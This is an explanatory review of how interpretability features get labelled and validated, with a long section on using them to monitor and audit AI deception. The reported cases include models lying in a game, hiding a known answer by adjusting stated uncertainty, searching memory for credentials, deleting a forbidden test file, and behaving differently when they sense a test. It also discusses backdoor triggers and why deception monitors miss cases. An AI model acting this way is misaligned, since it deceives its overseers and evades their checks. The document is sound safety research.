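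Output-based labels can also suggest inputs to try. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features with no known activating input and wrote prompts based on the features' output tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. In most of these cases, the prompt was a single token after the beginning-of-text marker, so it is unclear whether the features would fire in ordinary use.

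### What a feature contributes on one input

A feature can fire strongly without affecting the output much, and another can have a large effect when it fires only weakly. Melander and colleagues combine the two measurements. In the simplest version:

contribution = activation × change in the output per unit of activation

Suppose three units in an image classifier have activations of 10, 8 and 2, and raising each activation by 1 changes the score for "violin" by 0.1, −0.5 and 3 respectively. Multiplying these gives contributions of 1, −4 and 6. The third unit contributes the most despite having the weakest activation, and the second lowers the score despite its strong activation, but the units' top-activating inputs would not show either of these effects.

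For 50,000 photographs given to the classifier ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues measured how much each channel (a group of units that apply the same filter at different places) contributed to the score of the network's top answer. They used integrated gradients, which are less noisy than this simple product. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of channels that tend to work together.

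Groups found from contributions matched image classes more closely than groups found from activations, especially in the middle layers. They also predicted the effects of interventions better. Removing the 2% of channels most important for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely intact. Across all 1,000 classes, removing channels chosen by contribution disrupted the intended class more reliably than removing channels chosen by activation.

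The researchers also applied the method to models that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. In these models, the pattern that drove a cell changed from moment to moment, depending on which groups of upstream units were contributing. A label based on one fixed receptive field would miss this change. Nobody has yet tested these predictions in a living retina.

A unit's contribution is always relative to a chosen output, so choosing another output could give the same unit a different role. In a language model, a feature's effect on the next token may be a poor guide to its effect on the rest of the answer. The interventions were less effective in a vision transformer, and for language models the researchers have only studied how the computing resources the method needs grow with model size.

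### Four levels of validation

Some researchers validate a feature by checking that its decoder vector points in the same direction as a known concept. In a July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal compares this check with three stronger tests.

| Test | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric match | The decoder vector lies along the concept's direction | Whether the feature ever fires when the concept is present |
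| Firing check | The feature fires when the concept is present | Whether it also fires on other things |
| Ablation (setting the feature to zero) | Removing the feature weakens the concept in the output more than it changes other things | What happens when someone raises the feature, and whether the result holds for other kinds of input |
| Steering (forcing the feature on) | Raising the feature produces the concept in the output | Whether the feature fires when the concept is present |

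Bal tried these tests on a tiny network that compresses 32 artificial properties into eight numbers. The network kept 22 of them. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but two of these features, both with similarities above 0.999, never fired when their property was present.

This happened because the network had stored some properties in opposite directions along the same line, as if "hot" were +1 and "cold" were −1. The autoencoder used one feature for the whole line, and that feature could only fire on the positive side, so it never detected "cold". It still matched "cold" almost perfectly because the similarity measure ignored the sign. Forcing the feature to a negative value also produced "cold" in the output, so such a feature works well for steering.

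In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of 22 matches (77%) never fired, but most of the 22 had not passed the geometric test. Bal's summary misleadingly says that up to 77% of features that passed the test never fired. In a repeat run, 18 matches passed and three of them (17%) never fired.

Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Seven had a matching feature above a lower threshold of 0.50, and one of those features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that the problem isn't confined to artificial data.

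None of the four tests measures how often a feature fires without the concept, so near misses are necessary in addition to them.

Ablation and steering also need controls. An autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity only approximately, and replacing the activity with an edited reconstruction adds the autoencoder's errors to the effect of the edit. Suppose the true value is 10, the reconstruction is 8, and the feature supplies 1 of that 8. Using the reconstruction without the feature gives 7, a drop of 3, although the feature accounts for only 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the feature's part:

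new activity = old activity + D × (new feature activations − old feature activations)

D is the decoder matrix, and the result here is 9. They also recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size and using activations that occur naturally. Otherwise, a large effect may only show that the edit was large.

### When to withdraw a label

The first six steps below test what a label implies about inputs. Failing either of the last two steps rules out a claim about the feature's effects, but a label that describes only inputs can still be correct. The results apply to one version of the model and the autoencoder, so anyone who retrains either has to repeat the steps.

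1. Write down which inputs the label covers, including borderline cases, and have two people apply it to the same new texts. Withdraw the label if they often disagree, because it is too vague for the later steps to test.
2. Collect new inputs that fit the label without looking at the feature's activations. Set a limit on misses beforehand, and withdraw the label if the feature stays silent on more of the inputs than that.
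3. Sample inputs from the whole range of the feature's activations. Withdraw the label if it fails to fit more of them than the intended use can tolerate. A search index can tolerate many more mistakes than an alarm.
4. Try near misses, including unrelated text with the feature's most activating tokens inserted. Withdraw the label if these activate the feature about as strongly as inputs that fit.
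5. Paraphrase inputs that activate the feature, keeping the property that the label names. If the activation collapses, withdraw any label about meaning and consider one about wording.
6. Make the smallest edit that removes that property, and an equally small edit that keeps it. Withdraw the label if the first edit lowers the activation no more than the second.
7. Set the feature to zero on inputs where it fires, leaving the rest of the layer's activity alone. If this changes the relevant output no more than an equally large edit to another feature does, repeat the test with similar features set to zero as well, in case they carry the same information. Withdraw any claim that the model relies on the feature if there is still no difference.
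8. Raise the feature to levels that occur in ordinary text while the model writes. Withdraw any claim about what the feature promotes if a judge who knows only the label can't tell the resulting text from text written with a random feature raised.

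## Labelling safety-relevant features

How much harm a wrong label does depends on how people use the feature. A monitor tracks a feature while a model is working and raises an alarm when the feature fires. Nobody investigates if the feature doesn't fire during real deception, and reviewers stop paying attention if it fires too often.

Auditors who examine a model before release use labels to decide which transcripts to read. A misleading label usually wastes about an hour of their time. Treating an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that the model is honest is a much worse mistake.

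When someone steers a model by turning a feature up or down, the serious mistake is to misjudge how the feature affects the output.

### What an alarm is worth when deception is rare

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are deceptive. Its "deception" feature fires on 30% of the deceptive transcripts and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent | Total |
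|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Honest | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Only 30 of the 228 alarms are right, or about 13%, and the monitor misses 70% of the deception. If p is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, r the share of those on which the feature fires, and f the share of honest transcripts on which it fires, then:

share of alarms that are right = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

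The same feature would look far better in a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, where 94% of its alarms would be right. If only one transcript in 1,000 were deceptive, about 1.5% of its alarms would be right. The top-activating inputs might look perfect in every case, because the 20 strongest activations could all come from the 30 deceptive transcripts that the feature catches.

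Reducing false alarms improves an alarm's reliability more than catching more deception does. If the feature fired on 0.2% of honest transcripts instead of 2%, 60% of its alarms would be right. If it still fired on 2% but caught 90% of the deceptive transcripts, 31% of its alarms would be right. But with fewer false alarms alone, it would still miss the same 70 deceptive transcripts.

This feature could be more useful to an auditor. If a model deceives in ten of the transcripts under review, and the feature has an independent 30% chance of firing on each, it has a 97% chance of firing on at least one. The auditor still has to read the false alarms, but needs only one clear case to start an investigation.

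### Features for stories about deception

The best-known safety-relevant features come from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues often searched for them with sets of prompts, keeping features that were active on every prompt about a concept and discarding those also active on contrasting prompts. They presented each feature with excerpts from its top 20 inputs and an example of steering. When they set a "secrecy" feature to five times its highest observed activation, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user.

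"Scaling Monosemanticity" states that the work did not show any of the features to be *actually* useful for safety, only that many were plausibly useful. The top-activating excerpts support this caution. Those for "biding time" are about people waiting for revenge, and those for "treacherous turns" include companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. The autoencoder's training data contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so the top-activating inputs couldn't include the case that matters most, in which the assistant itself deceives a user.

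In one experiment involving the assistant, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A feature labelled as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers set this feature to twice its highest activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They found the feature by looking at what was active in the conversation, and a search for the label "deception" would have missed it. The experiment used only one prompt.

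### Lies that the "deception" features missed

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels help detect lies. They gave 38 language models a transcript of a party game in which the model was the secret leader of one side. The other players demanded to know its allegiance, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. Every model lied at least once.

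The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a public autoencoder whose features already had automatic labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

In another experiment, turning down more than 100 features related to deception, one at a time, did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. The same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself seemed to work.

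There were exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented a lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. A feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have.

The study is small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and it doesn't report firing rates for each feature. The instructions told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues don't claim to have observed spontaneous deception. A feature for real deception might reasonably not fire when a model is bluffing in a game. The secrecy feature may not detect lies either, because the game's rules involve secret roles and hidden loyalties, and the feature might have fired just as strongly if the model had told the truth.

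The features that did not fire could still have accurate labels. "I am a Liberal" looks like an ordinary honest sentence, so there is no reason to expect a feature that responds to text *about* falsehoods to fire on it. The mistake would then be to assume that a feature for descriptions of lying also detects lying.

### Comparing transcripts instead of searching labels

An alternative is to ignore the labels at first and look for features whose activations differ between good and bad behavior. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this with 149 prompts that offered Llama models a chance to trade on inside information. The features' activations separated cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused.

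The labels of the most informative features included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels make the result less impressive, because a reply that places a trade naturally contains quantities and trading commands. The features may detect the trade rather than anything about deception or ethics.

A LessWrong post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compares replies that conceal something with replies that confess it, using a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to deceive. Forty-three features differed between the two after a strict correction for the number of features tested, and the signal appeared again in separate releases of the data. It disappeared when activations were averaged over whole conversations instead of the assistant's replies alone, so a monitor that averages the same way could miss it.

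Some of the 43 features reflected language patterns the model had learned before the deceptive training. Confessions and denials use different words, and a feature that detects the wording of a denial would also fire on a truthful one. Comparing false denials with truthful ones would test whether a feature is detecting only the wording.

### How Anthropic has used features in its audits

Anthropic has used features in its system cards, the assessments it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) examines whether the model behaves well partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, the model took no harmful actions, and in over 80% of them it said that the situation looked like a test.

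Anthropic selected ten features that might support this recognition. Four had become more active on such scenarios during training. None was labelled "evaluation awareness". The labels included "Fake or suspicious content", "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God".

The researchers suppressed these features and four directions, one at a time. They had made each direction by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on a contrasting one. Every suppression made the model mention testing less often, and some also led to harmful actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features produced no harmful actions, which is good evidence that those actions were not just the result of disturbing the model.

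The features predicted ordinary behavior much less well. Anthropic tested this on 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model. When the model did not mention testing, the features' natural activations distinguished good behavior from bad only slightly better than chance. In a separate test involving financial crimes, suppressing the features caused no harmful actions. The features are therefore useful for experiments on what affects behavior, but they would be poor at detecting bad behavior. Anthropic left it to future research to study, with causal attribution, how they produce their effect.

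By February 2026, Anthropic was using attribution graphs as well as autoencoder features in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview showed features active during episodes of bad behavior, with their top-activating examples and the output tokens they promote. In one episode, Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain records, but the model's overly broad search accidentally revealed the answer in them. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became active, followed later by features for avoiding suspicion as the model adjusted its stated uncertainty to hide that it knew the answer.

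This helps an auditor who wants to distinguish an accident from a cover-up. But it is only one transcript, and it doesn't show how often the same features fire in innocent work. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) also points out that the system card doesn't report these features alongside its emotion directions, another of its main tools, on the episodes most relevant to alignment. That makes it harder to check one tool against the other.

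### When turning up a bad feature improves behavior

In another episode, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a coding task and began searching the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired during the search. From the label, one would guess that amplifying the feature would make the model more reckless.

Moderate amplification instead reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary methods and no longer considered looking in memory. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behavior before refusals took over at higher strengths.

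Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it. If so, the label would be accurate enough to use the feature to detect the forbidden action, but it would mislead anyone using the feature to steer the model. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so a steering result from an early version may not apply to the released model.

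Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, more directly measured the gap between detecting and steering. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the model's activity. They ranked autoencoder features by how closely their decoder vectors matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

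Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer to 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers but had a larger effect on the probe's reading. The gap between these two groups was smaller on data that the team had not used for the rankings (12% compared with 8.5%). Removing random features changed 1% of answers in the original test.

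Removing the shared features mainly made the model say "false" more often, whether or not "false" was correct. On 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". This did not make the model more honest, but someone who counted only changed answers might have concluded that these features control lying.

### Neurons behind harmful medical advice

The ADAG method, which labels groups of neurons by their causes and effects, has been tested once on a safety problem. Arora and colleagues used about 150 versions of a prompt that can lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. The rate of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 88.5% across versions. They traced the neurons involved, sorted them into 20 groups, and either set a group's activations to zero or doubled them. For each setting, they collected 50 replies to one version of the prompt,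 and a language model judged whether each was harmful.

Without any change, 28% of replies were harmful. The table gives the rates for five of the groups.

| Label | Neurons | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
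| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" group behaved as its label suggests. Without it, the model gave harmful advice far more often, although 21% of its replies were incoherent, compared with 5% normally. The "ridiculous-to-introductory" group had a similarly large effect in the opposite direction. It responds to the word "ridiculous", and its label mentions neither medicine nor safety, so an auditor searching the labels for danger would have missed it. Tracing the causes of the harmful replies identified it.

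Other labels were misleading about their features' effects. Removing the feature labelled "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful replies, and removing the one labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the labels suggest. These changes are too large to be due to chance, though with 50 replies per setting, a change from 28% to 38% could be.

The experiment is strong evidence that attribution can find the neurons that matter, but weaker evidence that the labels describe them correctly. It doesn't show that these labels are better than labels based on top-activating inputs, because ADAG's final summaries also drew on top-activating examples.

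### Tracing deception through a transcoder

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) traced features for secret-keeping in Qwen3-4B. In each of 100 prompts, they gave the model a secret word, told it that the word should stay hidden, and then asked for it. They followed connections in attribution graphs from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the answer. They kept a feature if its label concerned secrecy, concealment or negation and steering it flipped the model's response, which left 112 "deception" features.

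Lim and colleagues then steered the ten features that appeared most often. Turning these down made the model reveal the secret in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the secret in 21% of cases where it had previously revealed it, but also made it reveal the secret in half of the cases where it had withheld it. The label "deception" doesn't predict this second effect. They used only one steering strength, adding or subtracting five times the feature's activation, so some of these changes may come from disrupting the model.

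The graphs helped to pick out important features. Two of the ten, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the most connections to the others. Turning down these two made the model reveal all the secrets it had withheld, while turning down other pairs from the ten made it reveal 46% on average.

"Deception" is too strong a label here. A model that was told to keep a password private and declines to share it is following instructions, and it may not have said anything false. "Keeping a secret" would be a safer label. The tracing also started from words about secrecy, so it was unlikely to lead to a feature for lies that never mention a secret.

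Lim and colleagues kept the labels that came with the transcoder and used upstream evidence only to choose features. None of the studies above labelled the same safety-relevant features both from top-activating inputs and from upstream causes, then tested the two sets of labels on new cases. Upstream information improved labels for features in general in the CircuitLens tests, but it is still unknown whether it would improve labels for deception features.

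### Triggers and behavior missing from the data

A developer may need to find a behavior whose trigger appears in no available text. For instance, someone might have trained a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains a particular passphrase. Top-activating inputs can't reveal the passphrase if it isn't in the dataset. Even a trigger that occurs naturally once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million.

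The weights could help, because they contain the model's response to the passphrase whether or not anyone has typed it. If a single rare token activates a feature, reading the weights might reveal that token. A phrase of several ordinary words would be much harder to find, because methods like WeightLens look for single tokens. A transcoder trained on text without the passphrase may also have no feature for it. The response would then be in the part of the model's activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

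In the Mythos Preview audit, the autoencoder seems to have lacked a relevant feature. The model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and never mentioned that anyone might grade its work. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words, produced descriptions that referred to grading on about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its descriptions mentioned grading so often, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn the feature. The verbalizer could still be wrong, but the missing feature is not good evidence of that.

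Upstream evidence becomes much more useful once someone has a single example of the bad behavior. Attribution can then trace that example without similar ones from a dataset, as long as the autoencoder or transcoder captures the relevant activity. Someone still has to provoke the behavior first, through ordinary adversarial testing.

If the language model that writes or scores the labels is unreliable, upstream evidence helps only where people can check it without relying on that model's descriptions, for example by looking at tokens, activations and changes in behavior.

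### Which evidence to gather first

For monitoring, a team can start with transcripts from the work the monitor will cover and measure how often the feature fires on bad and good ones. Running the feature on them takes little compute, but finding them takes much more effort. With 100 deceptive transcripts, a measured detection rate of 30% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Showing that false alarms occur in fewer than one honest transcript in 1,000 takes about 3,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms. If 1% of real transcripts are deceptive, someone would have to read about 10,000 to find 100, so most teams will need to stage some of the cases, and staged lies may differ from real ones.

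A team that picks the best of thousands of features should test it on fresh transcripts, since one of them will probably look good by luck. The team should then test it on near misses, such as honest secrecy and discussions of lying. Upstream tracing can wait until the feature makes mistakes that need explaining. The main ongoing requirement is people's time. At ten minutes each, the 228 alarms in the earlier example would take 38 hours to review.

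Test results may not carry over to ordinary use. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits showed awareness of being tested, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. Because this awareness is so much rarer in ordinary use, most alarms there could be false even if the same detector is usually right in audits.

A good way to start an audit is to compare one suspicious episode with a similar innocent one, find the features that differ, and use attribution to see which of them affected the behavior. When Templeton and colleagues studied a model's answer to a question about Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. Attribution identified eight of those ten. They had picked a favorable example, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't rely only on the labels of the most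 active features.

Labels from top-activating inputs take little effort to produce and are still useful as a search index. Tracing upstream causes takes more work, mainly researchers' time, so it makes sense to save it for the few episodes that matter. If no suspicious feature fires, the auditor has learned very little about whether the model is safe.

For steering, it is best to test a feature's effect before labelling it. This means turning the feature up and down at several strengths, using random features as controls, and reading the replies as well as counting them. ADAG's medical test used 20 groups at two settings, with 50 replies for each combination. The total of 2,000 replies is practical for a small model.

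A feature should have a number but no label if it is merely the closest available match to a concept. In GPT-2 small, Bal found a few features that were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A feature should also stay unlabelled if its strongest inputs have no clear theme, or if the label fails the test for its intended use and nobody has found a narrower one that passes.

A monitor can use a feature that has no label. For this purpose, a record such as "fires on 30% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones" is more useful than the label "deception", and reviewers are less likely to read too much into the record than into the label.
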